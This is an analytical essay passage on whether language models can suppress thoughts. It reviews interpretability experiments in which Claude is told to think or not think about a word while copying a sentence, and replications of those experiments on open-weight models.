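Strawson and Metzinger agree that much of thinking happens automatically, but Strawson's view makes the veto harder to understand. If people influence their thoughts only by setting up conditions and waiting, they would presumably get rid of thoughts the same way. Someone who wants to stop thinking about her ex would redirect her thoughts by turning to a crossword and waiting for the thought of him to fade. Her decision to end the thought would work through the crossword, and it might fail.

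Some thinking does seem to stop more directly. A person counting backwards from 100 in sevens can stop by withholding the effort that each step takes. A tune stuck in her head continues without effort, so she can't stop it that way. Metzinger's definition covers every conscious process under way, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. But people who seek help with unwanted thoughts are troubled by thoughts like the tune, and being able to stop counting is poor evidence that someone could stop those.

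Alfred Mele distinguishes between trying to bring a thought about and choosing it. If someone asks you for a fruit that begins with "p", you can try to make one come to mind. But you cannot choose to think of a papaya before you have thought of one, because the choice would already contain the thought. So people can deliberately search for an answer without choosing which one comes to mind.

A person can choose which thought to stop in a way she cannot choose which thought to have, because when she decides to stop thinking about a papaya, she already has it in mind. But the decision may be as hard to carry out as an order not to think of a white bear. As with the search for a fruit, she may only be able to try to bring about the result, and if she fails, she will have decided to veto the thought without vetoing it.

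### What a mental veto would have to involve

None of these accounts gives a good reason to demand that a veto have no unconscious causes, or that it leave the mind blank. A person who turns to a crossword may still have vetoed a thought, provided that she did it to end that thought and it worked. A veto still requires a thought that has begun and that ends early because of the thinker's decision. The accounts make this more specific:

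- Ideally, the thought would continue by itself, like a tune. Stopping one that takes effort to continue is weaker evidence.
- The thinker must notice the thought before it ends.
- When she decides to let a similar thought run, it should run for longer.
- She must decide for herself whether to stop, and preferably when, without a red light or an experimenter to tell her.
- On Metzinger's account, she must also know that she is able to stop the thought. This is hard to test by asking her, because she could sincerely claim credit for ending a thought that had faded by itself.

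## Telling Claude to think, or not to think, about a word

In an experiment Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey gave Claude an instruction similar to the white bear one. He asked the model to write a particular sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", while thinking about aquariums. In other trials he told it not to think about aquariums. In both cases he ended by telling Claude to write nothing else.

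Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that Claude wrote the same sentence whether it was told to think about the word or not to, so any difference had to be in its activations. Unlike Wegner's students, who had to notice a thought of the bear and be willing to ring a bell, Claude did not have to notice or report anything.

### Measuring how strongly Claude represents a word

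Lindsey first needed a concept vector for aquariums, which he made in three steps:

1. He gave Claude the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded its activations at the last token before its answer.
2. He did the same with 100 other words, including "jackets", "glaciers" and "patience", and averaged the results.
3. He subtracted this average from the activations for aquariums.

The average contains what the requests have in common, such as the fact that someone has asked for information and Claude is about to give it. Subtracting it leaves mostly what is specific to aquariums. Lindsey made vectors this way for 50 words, including "milk", "trumpets", "sadness" and "secrecy". When he added enough of a vector to a model's activations, its word began to influence the model's answers, which is some evidence that the vectors represent the intended words.

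Real activations are very long lists of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with three. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the activations for aquariums are (5, 4, 3) and the average for the other words is (3, 3, 1). The concept vector is then

(5, 4, 3) − (3, 3, 1) = (2, 1, 2).

Lindsey compared this vector with Claude's activations at each token of the sentence it was copying. His measure was cosine similarity. If *h* is the activation and *c* is the concept vector,

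cosine similarity = (*h* · *c*) / (|*h*| × |*c*|),

where |*h*| and |*c*| are the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing by the lengths means that only the directions matter. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so here |*c*| = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

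Now suppose that at one token the activation is (6, 2, −3) when Claude has been told to think about aquariums, and (6, −2, −3) when it has been told not to. Both have length 7, so the similarities are

think: (12 + 2 − 6) / (7 × 3) = 8/21, or about 0.38

don't think: (12 − 2 − 6) / (7 × 3) = 4/21, or about 0.19.

Lindsey also compared the same activations with the vectors of unrelated words, such as "umbrellas", to get a baseline. If the vector for umbrellas were (1, 0, 2), its similarity would be 0 in both cases. In this example, telling Claude not to think about aquariums halves the similarity for "aquariums" but leaves it above the baseline.

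The concept vector comes from a moment when Claude is about to talk about aquariums. A high similarity may therefore mean that Claude is disposed to talk about them, which may not be quite what we would call thinking about them. Lindsey warns more generally that his vectors may carry meanings he did not intend.

### What the activations contained

Claude Opus 4.1 represented aquariums strongly about two thirds of the way through its layers when Lindsey told it to think about them. When he told it not to, the representation was weaker but still slightly above zero. Results varied considerably across 16 randomly chosen combinations of word and sentence, but on average the model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, the model often represented the word above the baseline.

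The representation tended to be spiky, strong at some tokens and weak at others, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in where the spikes fell. They also appeared when he had told Claude to think about the word, and so had given it no reason to stop. A spike that disappears by the next token therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude caught a thought and stopped it.

Lindsey ran the experiment on nine released models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and on unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Under "think", every model represented the word above baseline and more strongly than under "don't think". Most models still represented the word above baseline under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. All these models had been through post-training, so comparing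 them cannot show whether the effect was already present in the base models.

The older and less capable models typically had the larger gap. If the gap measured skill at controlling thoughts, we might expect it to grow as models improve. However, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* points out that similarities in different models are not on a common scale, so a gap twice as large need not mean twice as much control. Lindsey also cautions that the Claude models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say what causes any difference between them.

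Priming alone could explain why the forbidden word was present above baseline, so the result doesn't show that Claude has its own version of the white bear. Above baseline here means only that Claude represented aquariums more strongly than umbrellas or, in the layer-by-layer results, more strongly than zero, and the prompt had mentioned aquariums but not umbrellas. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* notes that Lindsey had no condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word.

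### Promises, threats and passing mentions

A word may become more active in a positive phrase ("think about aquariums") than in a negative one ("don't think about aquariums"), even when the phrase isn't an instruction. To test this, Lindsey compared positive and negative versions of several sentences that mention the word without asking Claude to think about it. He also replaced the instruction with promises and threats.

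| Positive version | Negative version | Gap in Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Think about aquariums | Don't think about aquariums | Clear |
| If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | …you will be punished | Very similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will be happy | …I will be sad | Very similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will donate to charity | …to terrorist organizations | Very similar |
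| There is such thing as aquariums | There is no such thing as aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
| I often think about aquariums | I don't often think about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
| If I think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | …you will be punished | Much weaker or absent |

The last row is the most informative because it differs from the second by a single word. Both rows mention thinking, aquariums, and a reward or punishment for Claude. When the outcome depended on Claude's own thinking, Claude represented the word much more strongly if thinking about it would bring a reward than if it would bring a punishment. When the outcome depended on the user's thinking, this difference shrank or disappeared. Claude was therefore responding to what it was being asked to do, and a pleasant or unpleasant tone was not enough to produce the full effect.

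Lindsey also put "I often think about aquariums" before the sentence Claude had to copy in some trials, and after it, where the instruction to think had been, in others. Neither position produced a gap like the one the instruction produced.

Promising Claude a reward for thinking about a word, or threatening it with punishment, worked about as well as ordering it to think or not to think about the word. *internal state control is a general property of llms* describes the gap between the reward and punishment prompts as somewhat smaller than the gap between the orders, while Lindsey calls the results very similar. The reward and punishment prompts both contain "if you think about aquariums" and differ only in the outcome, so the effect does not depend on the word "don't" or on phrasing the request as a command.

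In principle, Claude could respond to "if you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" as a person might, by deciding whether the reward is worth the trouble. The experiment would be more relevant to a mental veto if Claude had weighed the offer this way. But people often use such sentences to make requests. A parent who says "I'll be so happy if you tidy your room" is asking the child to tidy it. Claude learned from human writing, so it may treat the promise as a polite order and the threat as a prohibition. A better test of choice would vary the size of the reward, or set it against another goal, and check whether Claude's representation of the word changed accordingly.

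None of these comparisons shows whether "don't think" suppresses anything. As with the vision-language model described earlier, the gap could arise because "think" strengthened Claude's representation of the word or because "don't think" weakened it. Lindsey reports the gap between the positive and negative versions of each prompt, but does not discuss whether telling Claude not to think about aquariums left the representation weaker than "I often think about aquariums" did. That comparison would distinguish suppressing the word from merely not strengthening it.

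### Representations that fade before the output

In the Claude 3 models, the representation of the word Lindsey told them to think about was still above baseline at the last layer, which produces the scores for the next token. He compares this to a "motor impulse", as if the model were getting ready to say the word. He calls the representation in Opus 4.1 "silent" because it rose in the middle layers but fell back to baseline by the last, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote.

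The fading happened when Claude was supposed to be thinking about the word, and it kept the word out of the output while leaving it in the earlier layers. This is a little like thinking of a rude reply and not saying it. A person can avoid mentioning a white bear without getting any better at not thinking of one. So even if Claude could deliberately keep the word out of its output, that would be closer to withholding speech than to stopping a thought.

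Claude may not be silencing anything, however. Lindsey suggests that more capable models are simply more confident about the next token. If Claude has written "The old clock on the", it can be nearly certain that "wall" comes next, and a strong representation of "wall" could drown out the aquariums. The cosine formula shows how this might work. In the invented example, *h* · *c* was 8 and the similarity was 0.38. Suppose that, by the last layer, the activation has grown from length 7 to length 70, entirely in directions unrelated to aquariums. Then *h* · *c* is still 8, but the similarity is

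8 / (70 × 3), or about 0.04.

The aquarium part of the activation is exactly as large as before, but it is now a smaller share of the whole. If this is what happens in Opus 4.1, the fading is a by-product of the model's skill at copying sentences.

### Why an instruction might have this effect

Lindsey placed this experiment alongside others on introspection, but he says it may not meet his definition, which requires a model to accurately describe one of its internal states and the description to depend on that state. Claude doesn't describe its internal states in this experiment. It might change its activations without detecting them, just as a person can speed up her heart by running upstairs without being able to feel her pulse.

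Lindsey also thinks that Claude probably represents aquariums using the same machinery it would use to talk about them. People often ask chatbots to discuss a topic but seldom ask them to think about one silently, so it would make sense for the silent task to reuse that machinery. The representation may be only a side effect of preparing to write about aquariums. Lindsey tried to reduce this problem by telling Claude not to write anything else, but he acknowledges that it remains. The concept vectors do not help settle this, because he made them from activations that come just before Claude talks about a word.

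His proposed explanation, which he presents as speculation and did not test, concerns attention heads. These are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. It then collects more information from tokens with more weight. An earlier token with score *s* gets a weight of

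*e*^*s* / (the sum of *e*^*s* over all the earlier tokens).

According to Lindsey, some attention heads probably attend to earlier text fairly indiscriminately, so they carry a trace of "aquariums" to every token that follows. This would explain why the word is present at all in a sentence about a clock. He suggests that the instruction matters because the model also works out how much attention a piece of text deserves. It could store this rating with the text, raising or lowering the scores that heads give it. The model would rate text as important when told to "think about" it and as unimportant when told "don't think about" it.

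Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head gives each of ten earlier tokens a score of 0, so each gets 10% of the weight. If a mark raises the score of "aquariums" to 2, its weight rises to about 45%. If a mark lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to about 1.5%. The weight never reaches zero, because *e*^*s* is positive for any score *s*. A model that worked this way could follow the instruction "don't think about aquariums" quite well and still keep a faint trace of them throughout the sentence.

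The prompts that promise a reward and those that threaten a punishment, however, are identical until after the word "aquariums". Claude processes text in order, so its activations at that word cannot differ between them. Any mark that distinguishes them must come later, perhaps at the end of the promise or threat, or on the sentence that Claude is copying. This is consistent with Lindsey's suggestion that the instruction may lead the model to mark the tokens of the upcoming sentence. He also takes the similar results for orders and incentives as a sign that the marking is fairly general, and suspects that it developed to handle requests to talk about a topic.

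If he is right, the experiment shows that Claude can follow the instruction without regulating its thoughts. Claude would not need to notice that it was thinking about aquariums to think about them less. The mark would work by prevention, reducing how much of the word reached each token, as a person might avoid thinking of an ex by never opening the drawer with his letters. The experiment could not have detected a veto anyway, because Lindsey gave the instruction before Claude began to write and never changed it partway through.

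### How far the results extend

Lindsey tried only a few ways of phrasing each request and says that the results may depend heavily on the wording. Copying a short sentence is also unusually easy for a language model, which may leave it plenty of room to represent something else. Similarly, a person could probably think of aquariums while reciting the alphabet, but would find it harder while working through a tax return. Lindsey did not test whether a more demanding task would weaken Claude's control, as cognitive load is supposed to do in people.

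Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists all nine of the released models he tested as retired. Claude 3 Sonnet was retired in July 2025, before he published the experiment, and Opus 4.1, the newest of them, in August 2026. Anthropic has committed to preserving the models' weights, the numbers that define them, so its own researchers could repeat the test. Outside researchers cannot record Claude's activations, so they have had to repeat it on models whose weights are public.

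## Focus, ignore and don't think: reading unspoken words in Claude

Lindsey's experiment left open whether telling a model not to think about a word leaves the word more weakly represented than merely mentioning it does. Gurnee and colleagues, including Lindsey, made that comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They used a different measure, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say.

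### How the Jacobian lens works

At its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a fixed table of numbers, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Doing the same with activations from an earlier layer often gives nonsense, because the remaining layers have not yet processed them and may store concepts in different directions.

Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this by calculating how small changes at an earlier layer carry through to the last one. Suppose Claude is reading a sentence about a painting, and one of its numbers at the word "painting" rises slightly, halfway through the layers. This alters the last-layer activations at "painting" and at every later token. A Jacobian matrix is a table of such effects, showing how much each last-layer number changes when each earlier number changes a little. The researchers computed these matrices for 1,000 passages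 of ordinary text and averaged them:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*).

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) stands for the activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. Each layer has its own *J*.

The averaging matters because a single passage can be misleading. In a passage about breakfast, a change might make "orange" more likely only because "juice" is nearby. Over a thousand passages, such effects of context tend to cancel out, leaving the changes that make the model more likely to say "orange" in general.

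To read the activations *h* at some layer, the researchers calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)).

Multiplying by *J* estimates what these activations will contribute to the last layer. The norm step rescales the result, *W* turns it into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%.

With invented numbers, suppose *h* is (2, 1) and the rows of *J* are (1, 2) and (0, 1). Then

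*J* × *h* = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1, 0 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (4, 1).

Suppose also that *W* has the row (1, 0) for "orange", (0.5, 1) for "lemon" and (0, 1) for "wall". Without the rescaling, the scores are 4, 3 and 1, and the shares are about 70%, 26% and 4%. "Orange" tops the list, which means that, of the three words, it is the one these activations would promote most across many contexts. The 70% is not the probability that Claude will write "orange" next.

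Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by how far through the model they are, as a percentage. In roughly the first third, the lists are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they tend to contain concepts relevant to what the model is doing. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to write.

### What the J-space contains

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, and there are more tokens than there are numbers in an activation. A mixture of enough directions could therefore reproduce any activation at all. To pick out something more specific, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few directions can produce:

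*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where each *v* is the direction for one token, no *a* is negative, and *k* is usually at most 25. They chose 25 because about that many directions are typically active at once. Many of these are related words, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any comma, and at a single layer only one or two.

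To test whether words in the J-space affect Claude's answers, the researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that the J-space holds words Claude uses to work out its answers, as well as words it might say.

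The researchers also made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when Claude had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the inside part put the new item among its top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. Because Lindsey's vectors lie mostly outside the J-space, the two methods could disagree about how much of a forbidden word remains without either being wrong.

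### Citrus fruits and 3² − 2

In one demonstration, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the J-space at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked near the top. Words for the mental task also appeared, including "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused". In the final layers, "edly", the token Claude was about to write, replaced these words.

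They then asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the list moved from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. Priming explains this less easily than it explains "orange", because reading "citrus fruits" could bring oranges to mind automatically, while Claude has to calculate to get from 3² − 2 to seven.

In a third task, Claude had to read a passage and silently count the characters in each line. At the end of a 40-character line, "forty" appeared along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. Claude wrote nothing about fruit or arithmetic in the first two tasks, so a reader could not have told from its output what it was holding in mind.

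Claude can also bring a word into the J-space when nobody has named it. The researchers showed it a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it correctly gave "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. When they asked what part of speech the word would be, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. A mention of "adjective" cannot have primed the word, but the question about parts of speech might have primed the names of all of them.

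### Mentioning, ignoring and forbidding a concept

Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of these tasks, with five to eight phrasings of each kind of instruction. On the fruit and arithmetic tasks, they counted a trial as positive if the target reached the top of the list at any layer and any copied token. The pattern of results was similar on both tasks.

| Prompt | Example | How often the target appeared |
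|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The concept is absent | Almost never |
| Mention | The prompt names X and asks for nothing | On most trials |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than after a mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a mention, but above zero |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a mention |

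Telling Claude to focus on a concept has a large effect compared with giving no instruction, but most of that effect comes from naming the concept. If the prompts that mentioned arithmetic gave only the problem and not the answer, as seems likely, then Claude often worked out the answer just from reading the problem.

The ignore prompts provide the comparison missing from Lindsey's experiment. In every model, they lowered the concept's rate below that for a bare mention, so Claude can evidently weaken a concept as well as refrain from strengthening it. Telling Claude not to think about the concept had almost no such effect by this measure.

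Lindsey's idea that a model rates how much attention each piece of text deserves may help explain the odd finding that "X is irrelevant to this task" works better than an outright ban. Calling X irrelevant is practically a request for a low rating, whereas "Whatever you do, do not think about X" signals that X matters a great deal. In stories, a character who hears "whatever you do, don't open that door" usually opens it, so a model trained on human writing may have learned that an emphatic ban is a sign that the forbidden thing will come up again. This could affect the J-lens results, because the J-lens measures a model's tendency to say a word later. These explanations are speculative, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test them.

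If this explanation is roughly right, the ignore prompts work by prevention. Claude would treat the concept as background from the start, much as a person skims past a paragraph headed "for tax advisers only", so it would not need to detect or stop the thought.

The researchers' counting method may also hide some of the effect of "don't think". Suppose "orange" tops the list at eight of the ten tokens Claude copies after a bare mention, but at only one after a ban. Each trial counts as one appearance, although the thought is nearly gone in the second. Lindsey measured the strength of a concept at every token and found a gap between "think" and "don't think". Counting how many tokens the concept lasted would be more useful for detecting a veto, since a vetoed thought should be brief.

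The counting task gave a different pattern. The researchers measured how often the top number on the list was the correct line width. In Opus 4.5 this varied from 14% to 56% depending on how they phrased the instruction to focus. They suspect that the task was too hard and that some phrasings, such as "figure out the column number", were too vague.

### The comparison with the white bear

Gurnee and colleagues twice compare these results with the white bear effect, which they describe as an increase in a thought "relative to no instruction at all". They first make the comparison when they note that a concept appears more often when the prompt says to ignore it than when the prompt never names it. They later use the term for the finding that "don't think" has about the same effect as mentioning the concept. Anthropic makes the first comparison in its summary for general readers, writing that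 telling Claude to avoid a thought partly brings it to mind.

Telling Claude not to think about a concept makes the concept more active inside the model, but so does telling Claude anything else about it. Compared with a bare mention, "ignore" reduced that activity and "don't think" made little difference. "Don't think" therefore didn't backfire, but volunteers told not to think of a white bear usually suppress the thought better than this, relative to a similar comparison group.

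Claude also showed no sign of the reversal that Wegner's ironic process theory predicts under cognitive load, since the forbidden concept appeared no more often than a concept Claude was told to focus on. The researchers did not test for a rebound, which would require lifting the ban partway through and checking whether the concept returned more strongly than if it had never been banned.

The J-lens also shares a problem with the original white bear task, in which it is unclear whether a passing thought of the instruction counts as a thought of the bear. The J-lens measures what Claude is ready to say, and Claude would need to be ready to say "orange" in case someone asked afterwards what it had been told not to think about. The measure could therefore pick up Claude's memory of the instruction. A prompt could avoid this by describing a concept that people would recognise without naming it.

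### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

Telling a person to imagine that a green apple is red may make her think of "red" without making the apple look red. Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar in Claude. They showed it JavaScript code with the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python". While Claude read the code, they measured how strongly "python" appeared in the J-space. They also measured its activations with a probe, a direction they had found by comparing activations on real Python with activations on other code. They removed the J-space part of the probe so that the two measurements would not overlap.

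They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. Telling Claude to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-space by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

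Claude can represent a sentence as past tense without having "past" in its J-space, and it can have "python" there while still representing the code as JavaScript. This makes it less likely that "think about X" works by making Claude process the text as if it contained X. But the researchers compared the instruction to imagine with a neutral one, so part of the rise in "python" may come from Claude reading the word in the instruction.

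Anthropic's conclusion that Claude has trouble controlling patterns outside the J-space is broader than the experiment, which tested only whether an instruction can override what Claude has in front of it. That is a demanding test. A person who cannot make a green apple look red can still picture a red one when no apple is there. Lindsey's results also leave room for wider control, because his instructions changed how strongly Claude matched concept vectors that probably lay mostly outside the J-space. But perhaps only the small part of those vectors inside the J-space was responding, which researchers could check by repeating his measurement with that part removed.

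### "Damn" and other failure words

When the researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence about the painting, "bridge" still appeared in the J-space, along with "damn". The base model also failed to keep the bridge out, but the other words in its J-space were only general ones such as "thinking" and "thoughts".

They repeated this with 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 ordinary nouns) and counted how often "damn" or a word beginning with "fail" reached the top five at any copied token.

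| Instruction and model | Words beginning with "fail" | "Damn" |
|---|---|---|
| Don't think about X, post-trained model | 93% of trials | 82% of trials |
| Don't think about X, base model | 17% | 30% |
| Think about X, either model | Never | Never |

Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so the words cannot be a reaction to a copying mistake. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret them as a sign that the post-trained model is appraising its own thinking. They warn that they have not shown that failing to suppress the concept causes the words to appear; the instruction alone might cause them.

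The experiment could not easily separate these explanations, because the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial under every instruction, leaving hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Writing about people who try not to think of something also tends to describe them failing, so the instruction could prime "fail" and "damn" even if the model did not detect a failure. The base model's results are consistent with this, since it produced the same words less often. Post-training might then have strengthened the association by teaching the model that it can fail at following instructions.

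A better test would use prompts that sometimes succeed in suppressing the concept, such as the ignore prompts, and check whether "damn" appears only on trials where suppression fails. Researchers could also delete the concept's direction from the activations while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" disappeared, that would be good evidence that it depends on the forbidden thought. If it does, "damn" should also appear shortly after the concept, not before it.

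Other descriptions of this result go further than the evidence. Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". It also published replies to the paper that it had invited from outside researchers, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the failure words to error monitoring in people. They describe the words as appearing after Claude has failed to comply, although Anthropic's researchers did not report the order.

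Even if Claude detects its lapses, regulation also requires correcting them, and there is no sign of that here. A related experiment suggests that Claude can detect a problem without correcting it. The researchers first found out which of two outcomes Claude preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the other outcome. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space of the post-trained model, much more so than when the answer began with the outcome it preferred. Yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the choice it had been given. When the answer began with a factual error instead, Claude nearly always corrected the error or stopped. So Claude can correct an answer partway through, but a word like "BUT" or "damn" in the J-space doesn't mean it will.

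### Avoiding a word by keeping it in mind

Dehaene and Naccache had suggested a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate from automatic responses. A person sees a word, perhaps too briefly to be aware of it, and is then asked to complete a word from its first letters. She may automatically give the word she just saw. To give any other word, she has to know which one to avoid.

In the version for Claude, the model read a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre ..." Claude then had to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did not describe. The researchers kept the 63 items on which Claude gave the implied answer at least 85% probability when it should name it and at most 15% when it should avoid it. They then deleted the implied concept's J-lens direction in either the early workspace layers (38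 to 54) or the late ones (75 to 92).

Deleting "France" in the late layers made Claude less likely to say it, whichever question it had to answer. This fits the idea that late layers hold the word Claude is getting ready to say. Deleting "France" in the early layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say the word when it was supposed to avoid it.

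Deleting some of the early representation of France from Claude's activations made Claude worse at avoiding the word. If Claude avoided France simply by representing it less, the deletion should have helped. Claude apparently uses the early representation to keep the word out of its answer. This is the paper's best evidence for active suppression, because it comes from changing the activations and observing the result, while the comparisons of different instructions only measure them.

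The researchers also deleted a different concept from the same category, making a change of the same size. This had a significantly smaller effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison also helps because the researchers had selected items on which Claude rarely failed, and almost any disturbance would tend to raise such a low failure rate.

"Five times as likely" is relative to a failure rate that was already low. A rise from 2% to 10%, for example, would still leave Claude avoiding the word most of the time. In another reply in the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, points out that deleting a J-lens direction removes only part of a concept. That may be one reason Claude could still name France. Later layers could also have worked out the answer again from the croissants and the Louvre.

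Dehaene and Naccache interpret the result as the suppression of a strong, ready response, and compare the early J-space to the prefrontal cortex. But Claude may be redirecting its answer instead. To name a country other than France, it could use "France" to look for an alternative, find Spain, and say that. Without the early representation, it would not know what to avoid, and the croissants would make "France" the obvious answer. Redirection would therefore produce the same failures. Checking whether "France" begins to rise in the late layers and then falls would help distinguish suppression from redirection.

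Either way, Claude is avoiding the word, not the thought. The experiment suggests that it avoids the word better when it has the concept in mind. Claude can remember the concept and still follow an instruction not to say the word, but remembering it already breaks an instruction not to think about it. This may be another reason why "don't think" has so little effect.

### Holding two things in mind

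Cognitive load can weaken thought suppression in people, so it matters how much Claude can hold in mind at once. The researchers told it to copy a sentence while concentrating on either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a sum.

The two concepts interfered little with each other. At tokens where one was among the top ten words, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. A concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%, so Claude seemed to handle these two tasks at different points in the sentence. In one example, fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to 3² − 2 at the next word, "on".

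Combining the tasks impaired the sum most. Its answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence on 95% of trials when Claude had only the sum to do, and on 72% when it also had to hold a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache, who had proposed testing for this kind of interference, interpret it as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble people's.

Gurnee and colleagues did not pair a sum with an instruction to ignore a concept or not to think about it. Doing so would be the closest equivalent of asking a person to suppress a thought while remembering a long number. If avoiding a concept uses the same capacity as arithmetic, the sum should make the concept harder to keep out. But arithmetic also seems to push other words out of the tokens it occupies, so the sum might instead help by acting as a distraction.

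Another of their experiments suggests that redirection could work well. Claude read a list of eight animals followed by eight colours. Animals filled the J-space until Claude read the first colour, after which most of them were gone. Within a category, words could stay in the J-space long after Claude had read them, so new material seems to clear out old thoughts much faster than time does. However, Claude was reading these words and hadn't been told to get rid of the animals. A test closer to Wegner's red Volkswagen would be to tell Claude to think of a colour whenever an animal came to mind.

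### What decides which words get in

The J-lens shows which words are in the J-space but not what put them there, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The word "control" may therefore suggest more than the experiments support, since an instruction could change the contents of the J-space without anything in Claude that resembles a controller.

In their reply, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, count Claude's response to instructions as part of a strong case that it has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. They are less sure that these representations form what they call a stream, in which shared mechanisms govern what enters and current contents influence later ones. Without shared mechanisms, representations could enter the set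 by many separate routes, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. Claude's success at keeping fruit out would then be weak evidence that it could keep anything else out. Butlin and his co-authors see signs of a stream in the limited capacity of the J-space and in the way one step of a calculation leads to the next, but they do not find these signs conclusive.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a brain stays active without any input and can sustain its own activity, whereas Claude computes only in response to text. They suggest that Claude may partly make up for this difference by reading what it has just written and by computing in a series of steps from layer to layer. The difference matters for a mental veto, which ideally stops a thought that would otherwise continue by itself. In the copying experiments, both the concept and the instruction about what to do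 with it came from the prompt.

Nanda is persuaded that models have something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives a useful, if noisy, view of it. But he was surprised that Claude responded to these instructions at all, and especially that "think about X" made X more prominent than "don't think about X" did. He says he has no good hypothesis about the mechanism. He reports that his group had "moderate success" with the same kind of instruction on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public.

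## Repeating the test on other models, and what produces the effect

One replication of Lindsey's test covered 14 models with public weights, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families. They ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers used Lindsey's words and sentences but filled in the copied sentence themselves, so copying mistakes could not affect the results.

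All 14 models represented the word more strongly than the baseline for unrelated words when told to think about it. When they were told not to, its representation was close to the baseline and often slightly above it. The difference between the two instructions appeared mostly in the second half of the layers, as in Claude.

To compare models, the researchers took the largest gap for each word and divided it by how much the gap varied between sentences. On this scale, the gap did not clearly grow or shrink with model size, although each family contained too few models to rule out a trend. The researchers consider metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, an unlikely cause because even the smallest models show the effect. That is a good reason to look for a simple mechanism in small models, but it is weaker evidence about large ones, which could produce the same gap in a different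 way.

They also tested Lindsey's idea that a word's representation fades in the last layers because the model's confidence about the next token masks it. If so, the word should fade at about the layer where that confidence forms. Confidence usually formed in an earlier layer than the fading, but the layers where the two occurred were significantly related in only two models.

### A closer look at Gemma 3 27B

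A separate replication on Gemma 3 27B added a prompt that never mentioned the word. Compared with this prompt, telling the model to think about the word clearly strengthened it, while telling the model not to think about it barely strengthened it, by less than a tenth as much.

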